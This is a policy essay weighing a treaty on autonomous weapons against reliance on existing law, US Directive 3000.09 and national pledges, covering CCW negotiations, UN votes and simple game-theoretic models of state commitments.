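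The best reply is that the gunner attacks a particular trench because somebody has concluded that the men now in it are enemy soldiers, but when a drone searches for people who fit a profile, nobody has reached any conclusion about the man it finds. The difference is real, but the argument applies more widely than many supporters of a treaty want. If a weapon finds a tank by its profile and destroys it, the crew die too, and nobody has considered them individually either.

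The risk of error is therefore a better basis for a treaty that lets autonomous weapons attack tanks but not people. Software can often recognize a tank from its shape and heat, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on what that person is doing and intends to do. A farmer may carry a rifle, and a wounded soldier may still be wearing a uniform. People who accept Heyns's premise could still justify a ban on grounds of dignity, but they would have to accept extra deaths to keep the decision human if autonomous weapons turned out to kill far fewer civilians.

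### Spread to police forces and armed groups

Small drones, cameras and image-recognition software are cheap and widely available. If armies adopt weapons that hunt people, manufacturers will produce them in quantity, and some of the weapons and designs will reach police forces, armed groups and criminals. These groups could then kill people without needing anyone willing to shoot. Supporters conclude that states should prohibit such weapons before large-scale production begins.

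The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference, according to A News. Governments share the concern. The General Assembly resolution described in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) mentions proliferation "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". Police use raises a further legal problem. The ICRC points out that human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a target profile cannot establish that these conditions are met.

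Armed groups do not sign treaties, however, and no ban on autonomous weapons will remove commercial drones or free software from the market. A group with one competent programmer may be able to build such weapons without an army's help. States that kept the ban could then face weapons they had given up.

The reply to this objection depends on scale. A group might improvise a few weapons, but it would usually need a factory or a friendly government to obtain thousands of reliable ones. A ban would make both harder to find, so it would probably slow the spread of reliable weapons more than that of crude ones. That advantage will shrink as the software improves.

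The treaty's reach depends on whether it covers the development of weapons or only their use. The CCW applies to armed conflict, so a protocol that governed only use would not cover ordinary policing. The ICRC wants to prohibit both the development and the use of weapons that target people, which would also keep those weapons from the police. In September, however, states removed the references to design and development, and a treaty based on the resulting text would do little about proliferation.

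### Prohibitions and regulations

Supporters propose a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, while the ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that target people directly or whose effects are unpredictable. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on targets, time and area like those in the Geneva drafts.

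Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's two-part structure. Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on targeting people, but said such changes could wait for negotiations. The ICRC's August working paper proposed wording for two additions straight away.

One proposed rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The rule would also cover any other target profile that represents a person, which could include a profile based on body heat, a uniform or a face. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist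 Binding Killer Robot Rules*, ICRC legal adviser Georgia Haines told the American broadcaster NPR that these systems struggle to understand context.

This ban is hardest to justify for a sentry gun that covers a fenced strip between two armies, because no civilian ever goes there. But a soldier may cross the strip with his hands up or lie wounded in it, and the law protects him in both cases.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". Under the law of war, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, and a bridge may qualify by location. A hotel that an army is about to take over may qualify by purpose, and a bus carrying troops (the ICRC's example) qualifies by use. Only an object's nature is both lasting and fairly easy to detect with a sensor. The bus looks the same after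 it returns to civilian use, so the weapon would have to detect who is inside.

Attacking objects that are military by nature still carries some risk, since a tank crew can surrender too, and the ICRC says only that the risk is significantly lower. The rule would also give armies a reason to move their troops in buses and pickup trucks. Their enemies could still attack these vehicles, but a person would have to choose each one. The following cases show how the ICRC's proposals would work, assuming the treaty uses the Geneva characterisation of an autonomous weapon.

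| Weapon and target | Position under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles | Legal within set limits, because missiles are military by nature |
| A munition searches a small rural area for tanks | Legal within set limits, for the same reason |
| A munition searches for buses because the enemy moves troops in them | Illegal, because a bus is military only by use |
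| A drone searches for people carrying rifles | Illegal, because the profile represents a person |
| A drone strikes one bus that a pilot has marked | Outside the treaty, though the ordinary law of war applies |

The chair's September summary of the agreed elements mentions neither addition. In November, according to Anews, the ICRC was still urging states to prohibit systems that target people.

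### Votes in New York and vetoes in Geneva

Support for a treaty has grown substantially. After the previous CCW Review Conference, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries that had called for new law, and held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. By August 2026 the total had reached 130, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). In September, however, Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW.

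The General Assembly in New York, which decides by vote, has passed resolutions on the subject every year since 2023. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that the full Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, in December 2024. The votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, show how the requests in the resolutions have changed.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
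|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal talks in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completed elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument |

The majority held while the requests became more demanding, which is better evidence of its strength than the vote totals. In October 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. But such resolutions do not bind states and cannot override the consensus rule in Geneva.

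That rule gave a few governments great influence over the September text. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day, after officials had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. Their revisions removed provisions including one that would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. A week later, Austria said the result was well below its expectations, but still wanted to use it as a basis for negotiations. Türkiye stated for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

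Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed beginning negotiations at the November Review Conference. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate for a new protocol, according to their joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, and for much of the week delegates could meet only informally and in private.

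By the last night, a draft agreement proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. States did not adopt even this, and agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The Group of Governmental Experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was still open. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, saw only two more years of delay. The new mandate commits states to producing an instrument, not just its elements, but any one of the 128 parties can still prevent it from becoming law.

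It is hard to tell how many governments would have blocked a treaty if Russia had not. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, but the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent". News reports conflict on where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists both among the countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, which favoured a non-binding agreement.

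The political scientist Johannes Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, offers an explanation for this long deadlock based on a new dataset and text analysis of bargaining in the Group of Governmental Experts. He found that several great powers consistently opposed new rules, while weaker states formed coalitions to increase their influence. Together, these two factors hindered the concessions and gradual convergence that theories of consensus decision-making usually predict. Liu and Harjani (2026), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, attribute the divisions to geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries.

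States did converge in September, several months after Geith's article appeared, but they did so largely by deleting what the United States and Russia opposed. If Geith is right, persuading a 131st country to support a treaty will make little difference in Geneva unless the great powers also change their positions.

### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters could start negotiations within the CCW without consensus. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that threshold at 65, so the 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if they all agreed.

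But this route may only postpone the veto. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could argue that it has a right to block the final text.

A separate treaty would avoid this problem. Canada hosted the talks that produced the landmine treaty, and Norway hosted those that produced the ban on cluster munitions (Fortune, 2021). The landmine talks also followed disappointment at the CCW, whose parties adopted weak rules on mines in May 1996. That October, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 states signed it 14 months later. Human Rights Watch (2022) recommended a similar process for autonomous weapons, blaming the CCW's failure on its consensus rule and its lack of deadlines and common purpose.

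The comparison with landmines suggests that states could agree on a treaty quickly, but it gives less reason to expect that the treaty would work. By the 1990s doctors and aid workers had documented thousands of civilians maimed by mines, and many generals thought they could manage without the weapons. The evidence of harm from autonomous weapons is much thinner, and their military value is rising. States can also count and destroy landmines, whereas a change in software can turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one overnight.

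The countries most likely to join a separate treaty are not developing most of these weapons. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would not restrict their arsenals, at least at first. It could still bind its members' armies and arms manufacturers, and complicate joint operations with allies that had not joined. It might also influence countries that stay out. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but its forces barely used anti-personnel mines in the two decades after 1997. Such restraint may not last under threat, since five members that border Russia decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty.

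Russia argued in September that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive. If it wants to keep the subject in Geneva, a credible plan for a separate treaty could give supporters some leverage before 2028. Such a treaty would be most likely to influence countries that don't join if it focused on weapons that target people. The public would easily understand that limit, which would resemble the existing ban on landmines, and countries could join without giving up missile defences or anti-tank drones.

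## The case that existing law and national policy are enough

The governments that oppose a treaty argue that the law of war already limits attacks, whatever weapon an army uses, and that armed forces can turn this law into detailed rules for their own equipment. They do not claim a right to use indiscriminate weapons. Some also argue that a new prohibition would lead to more deaths by keeping more precise weapons off the battlefield. A few scholars have made this case more fully than any government.

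### Machines and real soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually behave better in war than human soldiers do. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to hitting civilians or damaging property unnecessarily. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may shoot because waiting could get him killed, but a robot has no life to protect and can wait for better evidence. It also would not act from fear, or from anger over a dead friend.

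Waiting helps only if the machine can eventually tell a family from a bomber. Arkin accepted this, and by 2013 he supported a moratorium until autonomous weapons could meet his standard. His argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against limits today. It also applies mainly to crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, because a machine will not act out of revenge but also will not refuse an order from a commander who wants it.

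Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would fail. Armies add autonomy in small steps, each with a sensible purpose. A defensive gun might get faster software to keep up with faster missiles, and a drone might gain the ability to finish an attack because the enemy jams its radio. No single step obviously turns a permitted weapon into a forbidden one. The states that gain most from the technology also have the least reason to join a ban or keep to it. Anderson and Waxman also objected on moral grounds that, if autonomous weapons proved more precise than the alternatives, a ban would lead to civilian deaths that could have been avoided.

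They wanted the United States and its allies to develop standards gradually from existing law, through legal reviews, testing and rules on where each weapon could operate. They also urged Washington to explain its principles openly instead of resorting to secrecy. Their argument is strongest against the ban campaigners demanded in 2013, which covered all fully autonomous weapons, and weaker against the ICRC's current proposals, which would allow anti-tank weapons within limits.

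In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), the legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller argued that machines should be compared with the people who actually fight, not with an ideal soldier. Critics point out that a machine struggles to read people's intentions or weigh civilian lives against a military gain, and they assume that soldiers do these things well. Real soldiers often do them badly, especially when exhausted or frightened.

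Comparing autonomous weapons with the human alternative is right for anyone concerned mainly with how many civilians die, but the comparison is easy to set up wrongly. The alternative to an autonomous drone is often a pilot who watches the same camera feed with the same classifier running, and so shares some of the machine's advantages. Mistakes also spread differently, because a frightened soldier endangers the people around one checkpoint, while a fault in a classifier affects every drone that uses it.

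### What each government objects to

Russia took the simplest position at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that there was no convincing case for preventive restrictions because humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. Russia agreed that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. A government could then call almost anything control, because nobody else would have a standard to judge it by.

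The United States wants more international work, as long as it clarifies existing law. At the same meeting, the American delegate asked for a multi-year mandate, smaller groups on particular legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law to its own weapons. The American government also sees a humanitarian benefit in the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper arguing that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

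Israel made a similar claim about humanitarian advantages at the CCW in 2018, but in recent debates it has mainly argued that human judgement before launch can be enough. It has a practical interest in this view because it depends on Iron Dome and developed the Harpy, and a rule requiring a person to choose each target would affect both.

India's objections are more about access to technology and its own security. Its ambassador told the September meeting that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatize emerging technologies, and that states "inhabit different security realities". India has fought wars with two neighbours that now have nuclear weapons. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. But it was willing to have states discuss how they carry out the agreed principles at home.

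Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, raised legal and industrial objections. Before the September text was adopted, its delegate said that the word "must" in the text only reflected duties each state already had, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the modern law on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It refused to accept that the text's wording reflected settled customary law, which would bind states regardless of which treaties they had joined. It also said that nothing in the text required states to share source code or training data.

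### China's narrow ban

China says that it supports a ban, although it abstains when the General Assembly votes on the subject. In 2018 it told the CCW that it favoured prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its working papers from 2018 and 2022 explain how few weapons this would cover. An "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
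- No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- It can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, adding a stop button or a target profile that distinguishes tanks from buses is enough to take a weapon outside it. Few generals would want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed regardless of the target, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore support this ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. The position is consistent with its objection in Geneva to limits on scale, duration and area, which would affect useful weapons. In its brief statement at the September meeting, China did not mention a ban and asked only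 for a mandate that everyone could accept.

### How American policy works

The United States has published detailed rules on autonomous weapons, so it is a good test of whether national policy can substitute for a treaty. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it with the current version in January 2023. The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

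"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to another 2018 government paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, settings and functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can make these decisions before launch, and manual control is not required.

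The directive also requires engineers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Operators must have training and a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. These duties overlap with the measures in the Geneva drafts, but they leave the commander to decide how long the weapon should fly and how large an area it should search.

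Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. In the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, setting or intended targets requires new approval.

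The exemptions depend on what the weapon attacks and whether someone can intervene.

| Weapon | Senior review under the directive |
|---|---|
| A drone with no autonomous mode strikes a tank that a pilot has marked | Not required, because the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun shoots down missiles while its crew can stop it | Not required, because it defends a crewed ship against equipment |
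| A supervised sentry gun fires at people who approach a base | Required, because that exemption covers only attacks on equipment |
| A drone searches an area for tanks that match its target profile | Required |
| A landmine explodes when someone steps on it | The directive does not apply to mines |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban any class of weapon, so a drone that hunted people by target profile could pass both reviews if the officials were satisfied with its design, testing and legality. Designers have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but the directive sets no numerical limit.

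Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official had given civil society groups the same answer in January 2023. Tan reads the directive as meaning that American forces currently lack authority to deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons. A more exact reading is that they need approval, and the public does not know whether anyone has given it.

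The Congressional Research Service lists laws that require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if the directive changes, to notify Congress of waivers, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws make the directive harder to ignore, but they do not let lawmakers veto changes to it.

Some AI projects also appear not to follow the Pentagon's wider guidelines. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously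 after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps staff learn the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, so the problem may well extend beyond the sample.

### Whether the directive still stands

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

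The memo's public text does not cancel the directive, and mentions neither it nor human judgment. The memo also has a classified annex that could have cancelled it, but later evidence suggests that the directive survived. The Congressional Research Service described it as current policy in March. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas from May, found that it was still in effect. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it, which would have made little sense if Hegseth had already cancelled it.

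The January memo could still weaken the directive in practice. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and he listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is not a statute, so the board might claim the power to waive the senior review, although the directive reserves that power for the deputy secretary. Officials might also argue that they need not notify Congress of such a waiver, because the law requires notice only of waivers issued under the directive. There is no public evidence that the board has tried this.

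The memo also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not restrict legal military uses. This policy contributed to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It benefits the government by letting elected leaders and commanders, rather than suppliers, decide how to fight. But it also leaves the law and the Pentagon's own rules as the main limits on use, which makes the rest of the case for national policy more important.

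The June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets the 90-day deadline for an update and also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable but does not repeat the standard of human judgment over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition without that person approving any engagement.

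A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update. He asked what would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host them, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. The deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 version apparently still stands.

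The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more of these weapons. A new command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Some lawmakers want to widen the directive, which now covers only weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend it to mission planning, and so to some decision-support systems, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

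### Official statements and the targeting doctrine

Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to Lyngaas. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the targeting doctrine that officials revised in April says AI is expected to initiate actions under human monitoring. It also warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for following the law. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

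Hegseth's statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because he described current practice and the doctrine describes what may come later. But his statement does not commit the Pentagon to keeping that practice.

The 2023 directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and it lets officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. Yet a Pentagon official told CNN that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The crew of a Phalanx gun can stop it but do not approve each shot. The official's claim is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop. By that definition, an operator would also be in the loop if they launched a drone that then searched for and attacked targets on its own for hours.

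### Whether the law leaves a gap

Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law does not need to mention a weapon to cover it. An army that unlawfully bombs a school cannot excuse itself by blaming software, and the attack is already illegal without a new treaty.

The law is much less specific about how closely people must be involved. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. This assumes that people plan and decide, but it doesn't specify how much they must know about each target or how long before the strike they may make their last decision. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where they may use AI in making them.

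Suppose a commander sends 50 drones over a town for ten hours because tests suggest they will obey the law about as well as infantry would. On one reading of the law, she has done her duty by studying the tests and choosing the target profile, but on another, she has launched attacks without knowing the facts she is required to weigh. States gave conflicting answers to this kind of question in September. The United States itself told the preparatory meeting that the expert group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when states should review modified ones. If governments need more years of talks to agree on what the law requires, commanders cannot be expected to find the answer in existing law.

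Existing law differs from state to state. The United States, Israel and India have not joined Additional Protocol I, although they accept many of its principles as customary law. Article 36 of the protocol requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. American policy requires such reviews anyway, but Türkiye said in September that it would conduct them only in accordance with its own obligations. A treaty could create one common duty, but only for the states that chose to join.

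The main objection to a common minimum of human control is that it would forbid lawful defences. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in less than seven seconds. If several arrived at once, a crew that had to approve each shot could lose the ship, even though there were no civilians nearby for the rule to protect. A base under attack from a hundred cheap drones would face the same problem.

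This is a conclusive objection to requiring a person to approve every engagement, but a minimum could take other forms. It could require the people who launch a weapon to know what it is likely to encounter and to set its limits accordingly. If the relevant facts are likely to change during the attack, it could also require that someone be able to stop the weapon. Phalanx could meet both requirements, but the 50 drones over the town probably could not. The directive already treats supervised defence against equipment differently from attacks on people, so a treaty could make a similar distinction.

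Opponents have a stronger argument when they say that nobody can foresee every defence armies will need. The 2012 directive exempted supervised weapons from senior review only when they defended occupied sites or crewed vehicles. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to weapons defending deployed drones and uncrewed ships. That change needed one official's signature, whereas under the CCW's consensus rule a single state can block an amendment for years. But the Pentagon could remove the senior review just as easily, and other governments would have little basis to object, because the directive is an internal rule that creates no obligations to them.

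## The case for public commitments by states

A government can limit its own use of autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty. For example, it could announce that its forces will never use them to attack people. Such a pledge is a promise to outsiders, unlike Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can revise on its own.

Supporters of public commitments expect them to reassure rivals. An army that believes enemy drones will fire without waiting for a human has a reason to remove its own approval step, because approval takes time. A believable commitment from the enemy weakens that reason.

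Pledges can also spread from one state to others. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. More than 30 countries have since made the same promise, although Russia and China have not.

A public commitment makes it harder for a state's own officials to field a weapon that exceeds the limit, because they must ask political leaders to openly break a promise instead of asking for a waiver. It also helps allies, because armies that fight together need to know what each other's drones may attack, especially when their own soldiers are in the search area.

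All of these benefits are larger if other governments believe the pledge.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by creating a cost that they will bear only if they fail to follow through. For example, a president who promises on television to defend an ally will look weak to voters if he backs down. Fearon called these "audience costs". Leaders can also sink costs, which they bear immediately, whatever happens next. Mobilizing troops is expensive even if they never fight, so it shows that the leader cares about the dispute.

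A sunk cost can reveal what a leader wants but, unlike tying hands, does not change what it is best for her to do afterwards. In practice, one action can both sink costs and tie hands, as the political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues about military moves.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They count public policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways of tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Their other two categories are instalment costs, which fall due in the future, like the cost of sustained verification, and reducible costs, which are paid at the start but which the state can partly recover depending on how it behaves later.

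These two categories come from the political scientist Kai Quek. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes experiments by Quek in which all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when high, but reducible costs could do so even when low. A military example might be paying for trained operators and jam-resistant radio links so that people can approve drone strikes. Much of that money is wasted if the army later removes the approval step.

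### A game of reassurance

Two simple games show when a pledge can work. Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint (keeping to a limit on autonomous weapons) and delegation (ignoring it). The numbers are invented and show how much a state values each outcome.

| A state's own choice | Rival restrains | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Delegate | 2 | 1 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, perhaps because fast machines on both sides could start a war by accident. But each is worst off if it restrains alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and delegation is worth

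2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Restraint is therefore better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is more than 50%. A state that puts *p* at 40% will delegate, because it expects 1.4 from delegating and only 1.2 from restraint. If a pledge raises its estimate to 60%, restraint becomes the better choice, by 1.8 to 1.6. Nobody has to punish a breach in this game, because a state that trusts its rival to show restraint has no reason to delegate.

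A state will have difficulty getting its rival to believe the pledge. A state that secretly plans to delegate would make the same promise as an honest one, because it gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival restrains itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990.

Sunk costs can help make a pledge credible. Suppose a state visibly spends 1.5 on keeping people in control of its weapons. If it then delegated, it would get at most 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, whereas it could have got at least 1 by delegating without the spending. The spending makes sense only if the state expects to show restraint and get 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A rival who works this out has good reason to believe the pledge. Any cost between 1 and 2 has the same effect.

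### A game of temptation

Now suppose that delegating alone is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because a sudden attack by autonomous drones could win a war. Delegation is then worth

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*,

which is always 1 more than the 3*p* from restraint. Each state does better by delegating even if it is certain that its rival will restrain, so reassurance achieves nothing. Sunk costs don't help either, because a state that has already spent 1.5 still gains 1 by delegating.

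Tying hands can work if breaking the pledge lowers a state's payoff enough. With a penalty of *c*, delegation is worth 1 + 3*p* − *c*, and restraint is better whenever *c* is more than 1. But both states have to face such a penalty. If only one does, its rival can delegate and get 4, while the state that kept its word gets 0.

A conditional pledge reduces this danger. Each state could promise to show restraint as long as the other does, and accept a penalty of 2 only if it delegates while the other is showing restraint. Delegating alone is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, which turns the game of temptation back into the game of reassurance. Each state again needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will show restraint, but neither has promised to show restraint while the other delegates. The penalty works only if others have some way to check who broke the agreement.

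A pledge therefore has to meet different requirements in the two games. Where states mainly fear each other, it has to be believable, so clear wording and visible spending help. Where they are tempted to cheat, it also has to penalise cheating. Neither game applies to some weapons. If two navies both prefer to have fast missile defences, they gain nothing from mutual restraint over mutual delegation, so they have no reason to promise it.

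In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a harder version of the temptation problem. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful future AI to threaten their survival. A pledge would be credible only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the possible gains are so large that ordinary damage to a country's reputation would probably not outweigh them. They also doubt that sunk costs would help, because an aggressive government would gladly accept them to avoid being attacked while it waited for a chance to break the pledge.

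The stakes with drones are much lower, so smaller penalties might be enough. But two of the problems they identify also apply to drones. The gains from breaking a promise can grow after a state makes it. If better software raised the value of delegating alone from 4 to 6, a penalty of 2 would no longer deter a state whose rival was certain to show restraint. Intentions can also change, since a new government may want different things.

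### The Political Declaration

The United States has led the broadest attempt at public commitments on military AI. It launched a draft declaration at a conference in The Hague in February 2023, according to The Independent's *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*. SoylentNews' *Responsible use of AI in the military?* reproduces the draft's 12 points, which include calls for human control of nuclear decisions and for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that no other country publicly signed the draft.

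The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, published that November, has ten measures and omits both provisions. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November, and Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries, not including China, had joined by mid-month. The total later reached 60, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Removing the two provisions may have made the text easier to sign, but the United States also had nine months to persuade other governments.

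The ten measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, testing throughout a system's life, and training that reduces automation bias. They also include safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the measures requires a person to approve a strike, and none limits the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack or how long it may search for them.

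Two Pentagon officials, one of whom worked on the text, wrote in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration adds no obligations under international law (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Under it, states should make their development methods auditable, but only by their own defence staff. It applies to payroll and promotions software as well as to weapons, which helps to explain why so much of the wording is general.

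Outsiders would therefore struggle to show that a state had broken the Declaration. An army could send drones to hunt people across a city for hours and still claim to be complying if it had tested the drones, trained the crews and involved senior officials. In the game of temptation, a state would lose almost nothing by breaking the Declaration because nobody could establish that it had done so.

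The Declaration led to regular contact between governments. In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met in the United States and planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense reported that American officials wanted annual meetings, with workshops and wargames in between. Such contact can help allies agree on standards, but it does less to reassure rivals, because China and Russia did not endorse the Declaration.

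### The REAIM summits

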